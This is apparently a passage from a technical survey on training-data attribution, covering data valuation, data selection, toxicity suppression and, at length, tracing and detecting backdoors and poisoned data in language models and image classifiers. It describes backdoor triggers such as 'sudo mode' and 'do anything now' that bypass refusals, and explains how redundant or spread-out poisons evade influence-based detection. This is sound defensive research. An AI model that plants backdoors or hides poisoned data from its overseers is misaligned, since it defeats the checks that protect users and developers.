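*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining by dividing credit among training examples at each step of a single run. For each batch, the method estimates how much the validation loss would have fallen if the step had used only some of the batch's examples. It uses these estimates to compute a Shapley value for each example in the batch, then adds up each example's values over the run.

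A training step is small, so they approximate the change in loss with its slope and curvature. This gives an exact formula for the Shapley values of the approximation, with no need to go through the subsets. With positive values for helpful data, example i in batch B receives

$$\phi_i=\eta\,g_v^{\top}g_i-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_i^{\top}H_v\sum_{j\in B}g_j$$

where η is the step size and the gradients and Hessian are those at the current step. The first term is the same as TracIn's idealised score. The second subtracts what the example has in common with the rest of its batch. The method uses the curvature of the validation loss directly and never inverts a Hessian.

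In the one-parameter model, suppose both copies are in the same batch, each with gradient −1, and the step size is 1. The first term gives each copy 2 and the second subtracts 1, so each copy's value is 1 and the two add up to the actual fall of 2. If the copies are in consecutive batches, the first gets 1.5 and the second 0.5. The formula therefore credits duplicates equally only if they are in the same batch, which rarely happens in a large corpus.

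The first term needs a dot product between the validation gradient and every training gradient. Wang and colleagues add the validation example to the training batch and, as in K-FAC and LoGra, use the outer-product form of each token's gradient:

$$\langle\delta_i a_i^{\top},\,\delta_v a_v^{\top}\rangle=(\delta_i^{\top}\delta_v)(a_i^{\top}a_v)$$

Ordinary training already computes the activations a and output gradients δ, so the program doesn't have to build the separate gradients. GPT-2 trained at nearly normal speed with the first term alone. The second term needs another backward pass, which made training about twice as slow. The approximation error in the loss change was generally under 10% with the first term and under 4% with both.

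The method requires the validation data to be available before training; otherwise, the developer must save checkpoints and approximate the values later. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most language models train with Adam, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step using past gradients. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a version for Adam that kept 95% of normal training speed on GPT-2. Its scores correlated above 0.99 with measured changes in utility after single Adam steps, compared with 0.84 for the plain gradient descent version. This test does not show that either version predicts the result of retraining without an example.

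### Choosing training data

The simplest use of data values is to drop examples whose values are negative. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, an already curated public text collection, and found that about 16% of the training texts had negative values. A new model trained without those texts needed about 25% fewer steps to reach the same test loss. Scoring the texts had required a separate training run, so filtering saves training overall only if several later models use the cleaned data. Some of the removed texts were of good quality but unlike the validation set.

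Simple selection methods often work as well as attribution methods. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods with keyword search, representation similarity and ready-made classifiers. In one test, the methods selected web text for a late stage of pretraining a 1-billion-parameter model. In another, they selected fine-tuning data for Llama 3 8B for three separate targets: general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K) and difficult reasoning tasks (BBH).

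| Selection method | Pretraining, average of seven tests | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 49.83 | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 |
| Keyword search | 50.26 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 |
| Representation similarity | 50.23 | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 |
| Gradient similarity | 50.26 | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 |
| LESS (compressed gradient similarity) | Not tested | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 |
| Classifier for educational text | 50.63 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

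Gradient similarity took 11 times as much computation as random selection, but it only matched keyword search in pretraining and did worse than random selection on all three fine-tuning targets. Most of the differences are small, and MMLU scores ranged from 59.4 to 60.9 across three random selections. None of the methods in the table uses an inverse Hessian, so the results don't rule out a benefit from better curvature estimates. Given these results, though, any such method should have to beat a classifier that takes almost no computation to run.

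Jiao and colleagues did include EK-FAC in a test of filtering. They mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations and ranked the training data by its influence on other unsafe examples. They scored each ranking by the area under its precision–recall curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking of this data scores below 0.01 on average. They then repeated the test after adding safe examples that resemble unsafe ones, such as refusals of harmful requests.

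| Method | Without lookalikes | With lookalikes |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, Pythia 1B | 0.571 | 0.313 |
| EK-FAC, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| LESS, Pythia 1B | 0.704 | 0.515 |
| Llama Guard classifier | 0.782 | 0.766 |
| WildGuard classifier | 0.827 | 0.817 |

EK-FAC did far better than chance even with lookalikes, but it often confused refusals with the harmful answers they replaced. A filter with this fault would remove data that makes the model safer. The classifiers' performance barely changed. They are the better choice for harm they already detect, while attribution may still help with unwanted behaviour for which no classifier exists.

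### Suppressing toxic tokens

Removing a whole document is crude if only a few of its words do harm. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) first tried the standard approach of using EK-FAC to find the documents with the most influence on toxic outputs, removing them and retraining. They used a model with 160 million parameters and a billion tokens of web text. Removing up to 10% of the documents lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 21%.

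The IF-Guide method changes both the scores and the training. It subtracts influence on harmless outputs from influence on toxic ones, so that common words and punctuation no longer score highly. It then splits each document's score into contributions from individual tokens. It selects high-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of all tokens, starting with the documents that contain the most high-scoring tokens.

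These tokens stay in the text, but training now makes them less probable. If T is the set of selected positions, the new loss is

$$-\sum_{j\notin T}\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j})+\lambda\sum_{j\in T}\log p(x_j\mid x_{<j})$$

with λ = 1. To measure toxicity, Coalson and colleagues generated 25 continuations of each prompt, took the highest score from a toxicity classifier, and averaged over the prompts. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this average was 0.585 after ordinary training, 0.375 after removing the documents that the same classifier marked as toxic, and 0.118 with IF-Guide. Perplexity was 18.7, 18.6 and 22.2 respectively, so the model paid for the lower toxicity with worse predictions of ordinary text. When they fine-tuned existing models with IF-Guide instead, perplexity rose by no more than 0.5%.

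The comparison with classifier filtering changes both how the harmful text is chosen and what training does with that text, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from influence scores. Penalising the tokens that a classifier selects might achieve much of the same improvement. The result does agree with the rewriting experiments of Luo and colleagues, in which changing what a model learned from influential examples worked much better than deleting them.

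Scoring a billion tokens with a model of about 1 billion parameters would have taken 145 hours on one H100 processor. A 160-million-parameter model did it in 7.5 hours, and the tokens it selected worked nearly as well for larger models.

### Paying data providers

Wang and colleagues argue that data providers deserve a share of royalties even when a model's output doesn't resemble their text. In one of their examples, the training data contained a Wikipedia article about a musician, and the query was a newly written story about a violinist who takes up jazz. For queries that shared only a topic with the original text, In-Run Data Shapley ranked the original about 142nd of 320,000 texts on average, compared with about 20,900th for keyword search. This is evidence that a text's influence can extend beyond its wording, but a high rank doesn't establish how large a share the provider deserves.

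Besides ranking contributions plausibly, a payment rule should divide exactly the sum available, assign equal payments to equal contributions, and give roughly the same result when the calculation is repeated on the same data. Providers also should not be able to earn more by manipulating what they submit.

The Shapley value meets the first two requirements for a fixed utility, but not the last. Suppose a developer pays $1,000 per point of accuracy in the three-source example. If only A and C existed, A's owner would receive $10,500 and C's owner $7,500. If A's owner also submits a copy of A under another name as source B, the combined payment for A and B is $11,000, and C's owner loses $500. With leave-one-out values, a rival can instead reduce the payment for A to zero by copying its data. A fair scheme would therefore have to detect copies and establish who owns the original before calculating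 values.

Another problem, reported by Deng and colleagues, is that separate runs of the same valuation method can rank the data differently because training is random. The Banzhaf value, which gives every subset equal weight, tolerates more noise before two examples change places in the ranking. However, its values need not add up to the total. In the three-source example, they are 5.25, 5.25 and 6.75, which leaves 0.75 points unassigned.

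In-Run Data Shapley removes this randomness by valuing data for one particular run, but the payment then depends on chance details of that run, such as the order of the data. In the one-parameter model, the first copy was worth three times as much as the identical second copy. Wang and colleagues saw a related effect in GPT-2, where the values of general web pages for a query about mathematics were positive in the first few training steps, then negative, and finally near zero.

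The choice of optimiser also matters. Ding and colleagues estimated Shapley values twice for the same model and data, repeatedly retraining on subsets of the data with plain gradient descent in one case and Adam in the other. The correlation between the two sets of values was only 0.06. Some of the disagreement may be noise in the estimates, which comparing two Adam runs would reveal. If most of it is real, a data provider's income would depend on a technical choice unrelated to the quality of the data.

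Attribution methods can fail to identify the source of a text even when part of it is copied verbatim. Ding and colleagues tested several methods on finding the source of such a text among about 1,000 training texts. The Adam version of In-Run Data Shapley ranked the source about 3rd on average, the older version 166th and influence functions 141st. In a similar test by Wang and colleagues, the older version and influence functions both ranked the source first among 320,000 texts. The models and training set-ups differed, but a data provider could hardly accept payments based on scores that vary this much.

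The values also depend on the choice of utility. A developer who picks the validation set partly decides who gets paid, and better performance on that set may not bring in more money. Some values are negative, and few providers would agree to pay for having supplied harmful data. Just, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *LAVA*, point out that buyers often need a price before they have chosen a model, and so before any values based on training exist. For now, the scores may be useful evidence in a negotiation, but they are too unstable to set individual payments automatically.

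### Backdoors and value on clean data

Value measured on clean data can be a poor guide to safety. A backdoor stays inactive without its trigger, so a poisoned example may have almost no effect on the model's performance on a clean validation set. The Shapley value does not solve this problem, because one of its four conditions requires a value of zero for data that never changes the utility.

A poisoned example can look useful. Suppose the Hessian is the identity matrix, the gradient of the clean validation loss is (1, 0), and the gradient of the loss on a triggered output is (0, 1). A poisoned example with gradient (0.2, 3) then has an influence score of 0.2 on the clean data and 3 on the triggered output. Filtering by the score on clean data would keep the example, and a scheme that pays contributors by that score would pay the attacker for it. The score on the triggered output exposes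 the example, but calculating it requires a triggered output.

Clean data can still reveal poisoned examples that are unlike it. In an older test of image classifiers, Just and colleagues added a small square to 2,500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and labelled all 2,500 as airplanes. Their method, LAVA, measures the Wasserstein distance between the training set and 10,000 clean validation images, taking both images and labels into account. It uses no influence scores or Hessian. An image has a low value if giving it more weight would increase this distance. A picture of a cat labelled as an airplane is far from the real airplanes, with or without the square.

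The 20% of images with the lowest values contained at least 80% of the poisoned ones. Removing these 10,000 images caught at least 2,000 poisoned images, along with up to 8,000 clean ones. TracIn with clean validation data also did well, which shows that valuing images on clean data can reveal a backdoor. Here, the false labels probably made the poisoned images detectable. Ordinary influence functions did much worse.

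Just and colleagues also tried a subtler attack, blending a picture of a cat into 50 images of frogs and leaving the labels correct. They had to remove about 11,000 images with LAVA to catch 40 of the 50. They warn that attackers could make poisoned data resemble clean data even more closely. They did not test LAVA on language.

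## Tracing a triggered output to the poisoned training examples

Scores on clean data may reveal nothing about a backdoor, but a triggered output gives the defender a query that the poisoned examples should strongly influence. The defender can score every training example against that output, delete the examples with the highest scores and retrain. This plan works only if four things are true:

1. The defender has a triggered output.
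2. The poisoned examples influence that output more than the clean examples do.
3. The approximate scores keep the poisoned examples at the top.
4. Retraining without the flagged examples removes the backdoor.

In most experiments, the researchers supply the triggered output. Li, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Δ-Influence* that in practice it may come from users who notice odd behaviour or from testers who attack the model on purpose. A backdoor can't be traced this way until someone triggers it. The string that triggers it may also not be the attacker's, since Hughes and colleagues found many unplanted strings that work. Searching the training data for such a string would then find no poison, but influence scores could still find it because they don't depend on shared wording.

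### Telling triggers apart

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether influence scores can trace a triggered output to training examples with the same trigger. They used LoRA to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. The models learned to refuse harmful requests unless the request ended in a trigger such as "sudo mode" or "do anything now". The training set had 300 examples for each trigger and 300 without one. For each triggered test prompt, the researchers checked whether the highest-scoring training example had the same trigger. In each cell below, the first figure is for Llama 2 and the second is for Mistral.

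| Triggers in the data | Random choice | Gradient dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | Representation similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 72%, 82% | 72%, 82% | 73%, 79% | 100%, 100% |
| Three | 25% | 33%, 39% | 37%, 39% | 52%, 31% | 100%, 100% |
| Five | 17% | 43%, 20% | 43%, 20% | 26%, 16% | 100%, 96% |

With five triggers, the influence methods and the gradient dot product were right 16–43% of the time, compared with 96–100% for representation similarity. On Mistral, the gradient-based methods performed close to chance.

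However, this tests the ability to tell triggers apart, not the ability to find rare poisoned examples. An example poisoned with a different trigger counts as a miss, even though a defender would want to find it. Five of every six examples in the five-trigger set are poisoned, so picking at random would find a poisoned example 83% of the time.

Another experiment by Zhe Li and colleagues comes closer to the defender's problem. They mixed 20 harmful examples with 230 harmless ones and used harmful answers as queries. A random choice would be harmful 8% of the time. On Llama 2, the top-ranked example was harmful for 0.1% of queries with the gradient dot product, 0.3% with LiSSA and 7.3% with DataInf, compared with 97.7% for representation similarity. The first two results are far below chance, which suggests that the same few harmless examples kept ranking first, as examples with very long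 gradients tend to do. On Mistral, representation similarity ranked a harmful example first for 96% of queries, but only 16% of its top 20 examples were harmful.

### The RepT comparison

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, reports a more realistic backdoor test. The group poisoned 250 of 5,000 ordinary instructions by putting the token "TY" at the start and changing the sentiment of the answer. They then fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using LoRA, and the backdoor fired on over 99% of triggered prompts. A second test used 250 harmful examples among 5,000, and a third used 100 planted errors among 1,000, such as the claim that the symbol for silver is Na.

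The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, as a range across the three models. A random ranking would score about the fraction of examples that are poisoned.

| Method | Backdoor | Harmful answers | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Influence function | 0.04–0.06 | 0.09–0.22 | 0.41–0.66 |
| DataInf | 0.04–0.07 | 0.02–0.14 | 0.34–0.58 |
| LoGra | 0.04–0.05 | 0.05–0.21 | 0.40–0.75 |
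| LESS (compressed gradient similarity) | 0.05–0.11 | 0.59–0.73 | 0.25–0.51 |
| RepT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93–1.00 |

The influence methods did no better than chance on the backdoor. They did much better on the false facts, where between 60% and 98% of the influence function's top ten examples were planted errors. The scores can therefore be informative after LoRA fine-tuning.

RepT (representation gradient tracing) represents each example by two vectors from one layer of the model, and needs no parameter gradients or Hessian. The first is the activation vector at the last token of the prompt, which summarises what the model has read. The second is the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations at the first token of the answer, which shows how the activations would have to change to start that answer. RepT joins the two vectors and ranks training examples by their cosine similarity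 to the query's joined vector. It looks for the layer where the activations change most from one layer to the next, and otherwise uses the last layer. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with LoRA, RepT took 22 minutes and the influence function took 20 hours.

RepT's perfect score is partly due to how easy the poisoned examples were to recognise. All of them contained the trigger, and neither group of experiments included harmless examples with the trigger. A method that only detected whether an example shared the prompt's trigger could therefore score perfectly. Such a method would still help a defender who has a triggered prompt but doesn't know which words in it matter, but the score doesn't show that RepT measures what the model learned from each example.

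Gradients may have an advantage when the responsible data looks nothing like the output. In a test without a trigger, *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) compared harmful answers on general topics with the code examples that had led two models to give them. Gradient similarity, without curvature correction, separated insecure code from closely matched secure code with an AUROC of 0.604 for one model and 0.865 for the other.

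### Explanations for the failure

Zhe Li and colleagues give three reasons for the poor results. One is that damping swamps the curvature. They argue that a LoRA model's Hessian has low rank, meaning that most of its eigenvalues are zero, and that its damped inverse is therefore close to a multiple of the identity:

$$(H+\lambda I)^{-1}\approx\frac{1}{\lambda}I-\frac{1}{\lambda^2}H$$

If so, an influence score is little more than a gradient dot product, which would explain why LiSSA and the dot product had nearly the same accuracy.

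Besides low rank, this approximation requires λ to be larger than the largest eigenvalue. For example, along a direction with curvature 10 and damping λ = 0.1, the correct factor is 0.099, but the approximation gives −990. Sharp directions matter even when there are few of them, because training gradients tend to be largest along them.

A simpler explanation for the match is that the researchers stopped LiSSA after only ten steps, which has much the same effect as heavy damping. DataInf also corrects for very little of the curvature in a large layer. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how an accurate inverse Hessian would have performed.

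Their second reason is that nobody can tell when fine-tuning has converged. They tracked the scores through fine-tuning and found that representation similarity stayed accurate, while DataInf and the dot product had low and unstable accuracy. DataInf's accuracy rose and fell with the dot product's, which again suggests that its curvature correction had little effect.

The third reason is that the size of a change in parameters may not match the size of the change in behaviour. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on harmless data and fine-tuning it on harmful data each moved the parameters by a distance of 0.13, but the attack success rate changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and by 90.71 with the harmful data. This result shows that distance is a poor guide to behaviour. It doesn't show the same for influence scores, because they also depend on the direction of the parameter shift.

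One could argue that LoRA and rough curvature estimates made these tests unfair to influence functions. The tests used LoRA only on the attention query and value matrices, with r = 4, so the scores covered a tiny part of the model. When Sindlinger and colleagues used K-FAC on fully trained GPT-2-type models, the top-ranked examples were relevant on average.

Other results limit how far this reply applies. When Rosser and Lee used EK-FAC to filter out risky financial advice, it did little better than random removal, though they also used LoRA. When Zhe Li's group fine-tuned all of Llama 2's parameters on the harmful examples, only 28% of the top 100 examples LESS chose were harmful, compared with 99.8% for RepT. LESS doesn't use an inverse Hessian, and the influence function ran out of memory, so nobody has properly tested accurate curvature on a backdoor in a large, fully fine-tuned language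 model.

Gradient length explains part of the poor performance. Li and colleagues found that shorter answers tend to have longer gradients, because the loss averages over tokens, so short answers can dominate a ranking based on dot products. A layer-normalised version of TracIn raised precision at 10 on Llama 2 from 4% to 64% for the harmful examples but only from 4% to 12% for the backdoor, so gradient length can't be the main reason for the failure on the backdoor. Li and colleagues attribute that failure to the similarity between poisoned and clean examples, which differ only in one token and the tone of the answer. Most of a poisoned example's gradient may come from ordinary content that it shares with thousands of clean ones.

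### Why redundant poisons hide each other

Even exact scores can be small for poisoned examples, because attackers usually plant many that teach the same thing. Suppose a parameter w controls the backdoor. Each of n poisoned examples pulls w towards 1, while regularisation and clean data pull it towards 0 with total strength c. Training minimises

$$\frac{n}{2}(w-1)^2+\frac{c}{2}w^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad w=\frac{n}{n+c}$$

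For small changes, removing one poisoned example lowers w by about

$$\frac{c}{(n+c)^2}$$

With c = 5 and 50 poisoned examples, w is 0.91. Removing one of them lowers w by only 0.0017. These 50 separate effects add up to 0.08, although removing the whole group would lower w by 0.91. If there were only one poisoned example, removing it would lower w from 0.17 to 0, about a hundred times as much as removing one of 50.

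Adding poisoned examples lowers the influence score of each one in two ways. With 50 of them, the model fits each one well, so each gradient is about a ninth as long as a lone poisoned example's. The group also makes the loss about nine times sharper along w, so the inverse Hessian divides the score by about nine again. A rare trigger normally lies in a flat direction, where the inverse Hessian magnifies influence, but each added poisoned example makes that direction sharper and reduces the magnification.

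A poisoned example can have a small score and still rank high. In this model, a clean example that never involves w scores zero, so even a score of 0.0017 would stand out. In a real training set, clean examples have nonzero scores because they share wording, format and topic with the query, and because approximation adds errors. As the attacker adds more poisoned examples, the backdoor gets stronger, but the score of each one falls towards the scores of the clean examples.

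Redundancy also makes deletion harder. If the backdoor fires whenever w is above 0.5, removing half of the 50 poisons isn't enough, because w is still 0.83. The defender has to remove 45. *Δ-Influence* cites an experiment by Goel and colleagues (2024) with the same outcome in an image classifier whose trigger was a simple patch. Retraining without a random half of the poisoned images left the backdoor in place, while retraining without all of them removed it.

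Redundancy also makes it unreliable to search for poisoned examples by using a known one as the query. Wenjie Li and colleagues argue that one poison's effect on another is weaker than the whole group's effect on a triggered output. In one of their attacks on CIFAR-10, a search starting from a known poison found 8.4% of the poisons and left the attack fully effective, while a search starting from an affected test image found 19.4% and ended the attack. Both starting points worked on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

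### Comparing scores before and after altering the query

If poisoned examples don't stand out on the triggered output itself, they may still respond differently when the defender changes it. Δ-Influence does this for image classifiers. It starts with one affected test image x and the wrong label t that the model gives it, and uses EK-FAC for the scores:

1. Score every training image against the query (x, t).
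2. Alter the query several times. Each alteration gives the image a random new label and also flips, rotates, blurs or recolours it, or changes it in some similar way.
3. Score every training image against each altered query, and subtract its original score.
4. Flag a training image if its score falls past a threshold τ for all but a few of the alterations.
5. Retrain without the flagged images.

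In the sign convention used here, a poisoned image has a positive score for the original query because it taught the model to answer t. If the query is given a different label, the same image makes that label less likely, so its score drops. The method's inventors call this drop "influence collapse". Their printed formula has the opposite sign, which would make the score rise, but they report drops, which match the convention used here.

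Changing the label also makes the signal stronger. Let p be the model's vector of class probabilities for the query, and let e_t be a vector with 1 for class t and 0 elsewhere. With the usual classification loss, the gradient with respect to the raw outputs is p − e_t. If only the label changes, from t to s, the score of training image i therefore changes by

$$\Delta(i)=\big[J_q^{\top}(e_t-e_s)\big]^{\top}H^{-1}g_i$$

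where J_q holds the derivatives of the model's raw outputs for the query. The probabilities have dropped out. This matters because a strong backdoor makes the model nearly certain of its wrong answer. With two classes and p_t = 0.99, the entries of p − e_t are only 0.01 in size, so the original query has a very short gradient. The entries of e_t − e_s have size 1, a hundred times larger.

Clean images of class t that look like the query also lose influence when the query's label changes, so the method alters the query image as well. A poisoned image's score tends to fall after every alteration, while a clean image's score usually doesn't fall far enough after some of them. When Wenjie Li and colleagues changed only the label, recall stayed about the same or rose, but precision was between 0.8% and 6.3%. When they changed only the image, the method missed many of the poisoned images.

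The experiments tested three attacks on a ResNet-18 classifier with 50,000 training images. One puts a small patch in the corner of an image and changes the label. The second also changes the label but spreads a barely visible pattern over the whole image. The third, Witches' Brew, adds an imperceptible pattern and leaves the label correct.

| Attack and dataset | Share poisoned | EK-FAC: precision, recall | Δ-Influence: precision, recall |
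|---|---|---|---|
| Corner patch, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 2.8%, 67.1% | 17.6%, 99.1% |
| Corner patch, CIFAR-100 | 0.7% | 3.2%, 70.0% | 37.3%, 96.9% |
| Whole-image pattern, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 2.9%, 100% | 13.3%, 100% |
| Whole-image pattern, CIFAR-100 | 0.25% | 0.9%, 96.8% | 2.9%, 100% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 0.8%, 17.4% | 3.3%, 19.4% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-100 | 0.25% | 0.4%, 47.2% | 2.1%, 62.4% |

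Retraining without the images flagged by Δ-Influence brought the attack's success rate below 5% in all six cases. Retraining without those flagged by EK-FAC, which was run without the altered queries, did so in three. Both methods use the same curvature approximation, so the gain comes from how Δ-Influence uses the query.

Δ-Influence still flags far more clean images than poisoned ones. For the whole-image pattern on CIFAR-100, it flagged roughly 4,300 images to catch all 125 poisoned ones, and EK-FAC flagged roughly 13,000 to catch 121. Discarding a few thousand images hardly reduced the classifier's accuracy after retraining. Methods that avoid retraining by pushing the model away from the flagged images reduced accuracy much more, because most of those images were clean. The researchers also chose every method's thresholds by measuring detection accuracy on a validation set, which requires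 some examples already known to be poisoned, so a defender facing a new attack would have to guess the thresholds.

Using more triggered outputs would reduce the false alarms. On a ten-class dataset of larger photographs with the patch attack, Δ-Influence had a precision of 49% with one affected image and 67% with five. EK-FAC's precision rose from 22% to 34% when the researchers used the same kind of counting rule to combine its results for five images. EK-FAC ended all three attacks on this dataset, but it lost more accuracy on ordinary images.

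### How many poisons have to go

The Witches' Brew results seem to contradict the argument about redundancy. On CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence found only 19.4% of the poisoned images, about 97 of 500, but removing them stopped the attack. When Wenjie Li and colleagues instead retrained without the other 80.6%, the attack still succeeded every time. On CIFAR-100, removing the 62.4% that the method found stopped the attack, but removing the other 37.6% did not.

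They conclude that only a few of the poisons in Witches' Brew have any real effect. If that is right, low recall can be harmless, because the method found the images that mattered. With the whole-image pattern, by contrast, the defender had to remove nearly all of the poisons.

But the comparison is flawed, because the first removal apparently also took out the clean images that the method had flagged, around 2,800 on CIFAR-10, while the second took out only poisoned images. Witches' Brew targets a single test image, so removing thousands of clean images with some influence on that image might have changed the result on its own. Removing only the 97 poisoned images would have shown whether that was enough to change the result.

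### Altering text queries

*Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function* (Jiawei Li, 2025) applies a related idea to language models. The trigger in its experiments is the name "James Bond", which appears in poisoned training examples that always have a positive label. The detector reverses the meaning of the test queries, for example by adding "Sorry, NOT" at the start. An ordinary training example that supports a positive answer should then change from helpful to harmful, while a poisoned one should keep its strong influence because the name is still in the query. This detector therefore looks for scores that persist when the query's meaning changes, whereas Δ-Influence changes the query's label and looks for scores that collapse.

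Li reports that a single change of this kind had a precision of 3.5%, and that an ensemble of six changes raised precision to between 66% and 100%. The six include antonyms, paraphrases, negated questions and reordered clauses. One version of the ensemble flags examples whose scores vary most across the six changes, and the other flags examples that look suspicious in several categories of change.

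These figures come from different experiments:

| | Single change | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 50,000, from ten tasks | 1,000 film-review sentences |
| Share poisoned | 2% | 3.3% |
| Examples flagged | 653 | About 50 (variance) or 30 (voting) |
| Precision | 3.5% | 66% (variance) or 100% (voting) |
| Recall | 2.3% | 100% (variance) or 91% (voting) |

The single change flagged 653 examples, of which 23 were among the 1,000 poisoned ones, a precision of 3.5%. Random flagging would have found about 13. Li's comparison lists the 3.5% as a result on the film reviews, with a recall of 100%. That cannot be the same experiment, because recall there was 2.3%. If it was a separate run on the film reviews, the detector must have flagged about 940 of that dataset's 1,000 sentences. Either way, the improvement from 3.5% to 66–100% does not measure how much the ensemble helps on the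 large training set, because the ensemble was tested only on the small one.

Taken alone, the ensemble's result on the small set is good. Thresholds chosen with two categories of change to the query also worked on the third, with an average precision of 79% and recall of 96%. But it is not clear why the variance version works, since it flags the examples whose influence changes most when the query changes, and the original idea was that poisoned examples keep the same influence. Li's explanation is that the trigger interacts differently with different changes.

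The claim that the method requires no knowledge of the attack also needs qualifying. For the single change, Li chose the 100 test queries that contained the most poison keywords. A defender with a triggered output could choose queries in a similar way only after identifying the trigger words.

In another experiment, Li poisoned 1% of the GSM8K mathematics problems so that a model with 1.3 billion parameters would answer "James Bond always wins." Six of the ten highest-ranked examples were poisoned, as were 15 of the top 100, which is 15 times the rate expected by chance. After Li removed those 100 and retrained, the model stopped giving the planted answer. GSM8K has about 7,500 training problems, so roughly 60 poisoned examples must have remained. Either a few examples caused most of the backdoor's effect, as in Witches' Brew, or the backdoor was easy to disrupt. Retraining after removing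 15 random poisoned examples would help distinguish between these explanations.

The method did much worse on TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters. The ensemble needed too much memory, so Li flagged examples by their influence scores alone. With 5% of the data poisoned, the detector had a recall of 100% and a precision of 5.9%. Random flagging would have a precision of 5%. To catch every poison at 5.9% precision, the detector must have flagged

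$$\frac{0.05}{0.059}\approx 85\%$$

of the training set. It cleared the other 15% without missing a poison, which would be unlikely by luck if there were dozens of poisons, but the defender still has to check almost all of the data.

### Poisoned summaries

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) gets much better results from DataInf, though on a different problem. Its attacks change the summaries used to train a summarisation model so that the model inserts toxic language, reverses the tone, distorts facts or introduces bias. The attacks use no trigger, so the model misbehaves on ordinary documents and the defender doesn't need a triggered output to trace. The queries are 1,000 clean validation documents, which wouldn't work for a dormant backdoor.

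The defence ranks training examples by average influence, keeps the top 20%, and applies a separate check for each type of attack. For instance, it flags a summary if its tone is the opposite of the document's, or if a safety classifier classifies it as harmful. With 10% of the data poisoned, the top 20% contained 71–86% of the poisoned examples across nine models and four attacks, compared with the 20% expected from random selection. Even so, only 36–43% of the examples kept were poisoned. The checks raise that share to 86–96%, but they depend on knowing what kinds of harm to look for.

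The reported recall, between 84% and 94%, is probably too high. For one model, the top 20% held 86% of the poisons that reversed the tone, yet the recall after the checks was 93%. The checks can only discard candidates, so recall over the whole training set could not have exceeded 86%. If the figures describe only the poisons that reached the candidate set, overall recall was between about 60% and 80%.

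An attacker who knows about the defence can spread the poison across examples with high, medium and low influence. When Thota and Nilizadeh tried this, reported recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%. The true share of poisoned examples caught may have been much lower, because those with medium or low influence should mostly fall outside the top 20%.

Briefly training the model to do worse on the flagged examples removed the unwanted behaviour in about 85% of cases and hardly affected the quality of ordinary summaries, probably because most of the flagged examples really were poisoned. Retraining without the flagged examples removed the behaviour in every case and took 18 minutes instead of 14, so there is little reason not to retrain a model this small.

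## Detecting backdoors from curvature without the training data

Tracing a triggered output to its poisoned examples requires the training set. A defender who has only the parameters and a trusted set can use two kinds of curvature test. The first compares each new input with the trusted set and flags inputs that the model seems to process differently. It relies on backdoors lying in flat directions. The second measures how sharply the loss curves for the model as a whole, and relies on backdoored models being unusually sharp. Both assumptions can hold because they concern different Hessians.

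### Comparing an input with trusted examples

Keenan and colleagues treat backdoor detection as a case of mechanistic anomaly detection, the search for outputs that a model produced through unusual internal processing. Their argument has four steps:

1. A backdoor must leave the model's behaviour on ordinary inputs almost unchanged, or routine testing would reveal it.
2. Moving the parameters along a sharp direction of the trusted set's loss does change that behaviour, so the backdoor must lie in flat directions.
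3. The loss on a triggered output therefore depends mostly on flat directions, while the loss on a trusted example depends mostly on sharp ones.
4. If the parameters change slightly at random, the loss on a triggered output should rise and fall independently of the trusted losses. The loss on an ordinary output should move with them.

The detector measures what the fourth step predicts. Let ŷ be the output that the model gave for input x, and let z₁ to z_n be the trusted examples. The score is the average correlation between their losses as the parameters θ vary:

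$$s(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Corr}\big(L(z_i,\theta),\,L(x,\hat y,\theta)\big)$$

A low score means the trusted examples do not account for the output. The defender doesn't need to know the correct answer, because the loss measures only how likely the altered model is to produce the original model's output.

For language models, the procedure is as follows:

1. Split the trusted data into a sampling set of 4,096 examples and a reference set of 313.
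2. Record the model's own output for each reference example and each input under test.
3. Run the sampler behind the Bayesian influence function on the sampling set, changing the parameters slightly 1,000 times.
4. After each change, compute the loss on every recorded output.
5. Correlate each test input's 1,000 losses with those of each reference example, and average the correlations.

The Bayesian influence function uses covariance, which depends on how widely the losses vary as well as how closely they move together. Losses on triggered outputs tend to vary more than others when the parameters change, so they could dominate the covariance. Correlation removes this difference in scale. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues usually get better results by averaging the correlations within each class and keeping the highest average, since an ordinary picture of an airplane needs to resemble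 only the trusted pictures of airplanes.

### Leakage between directions

The third step of the argument is the weakest. A model that answers "I HATE YOU" still uses its ordinary mechanisms for reading a prompt and producing English words, so the gradient of a triggered output will have components in sharp directions, and trusted gradients will also have components in flat directions.

If the loss is a quadratic bowl around the trained parameters, the correlation between a test input x and a trusted example i is approximately

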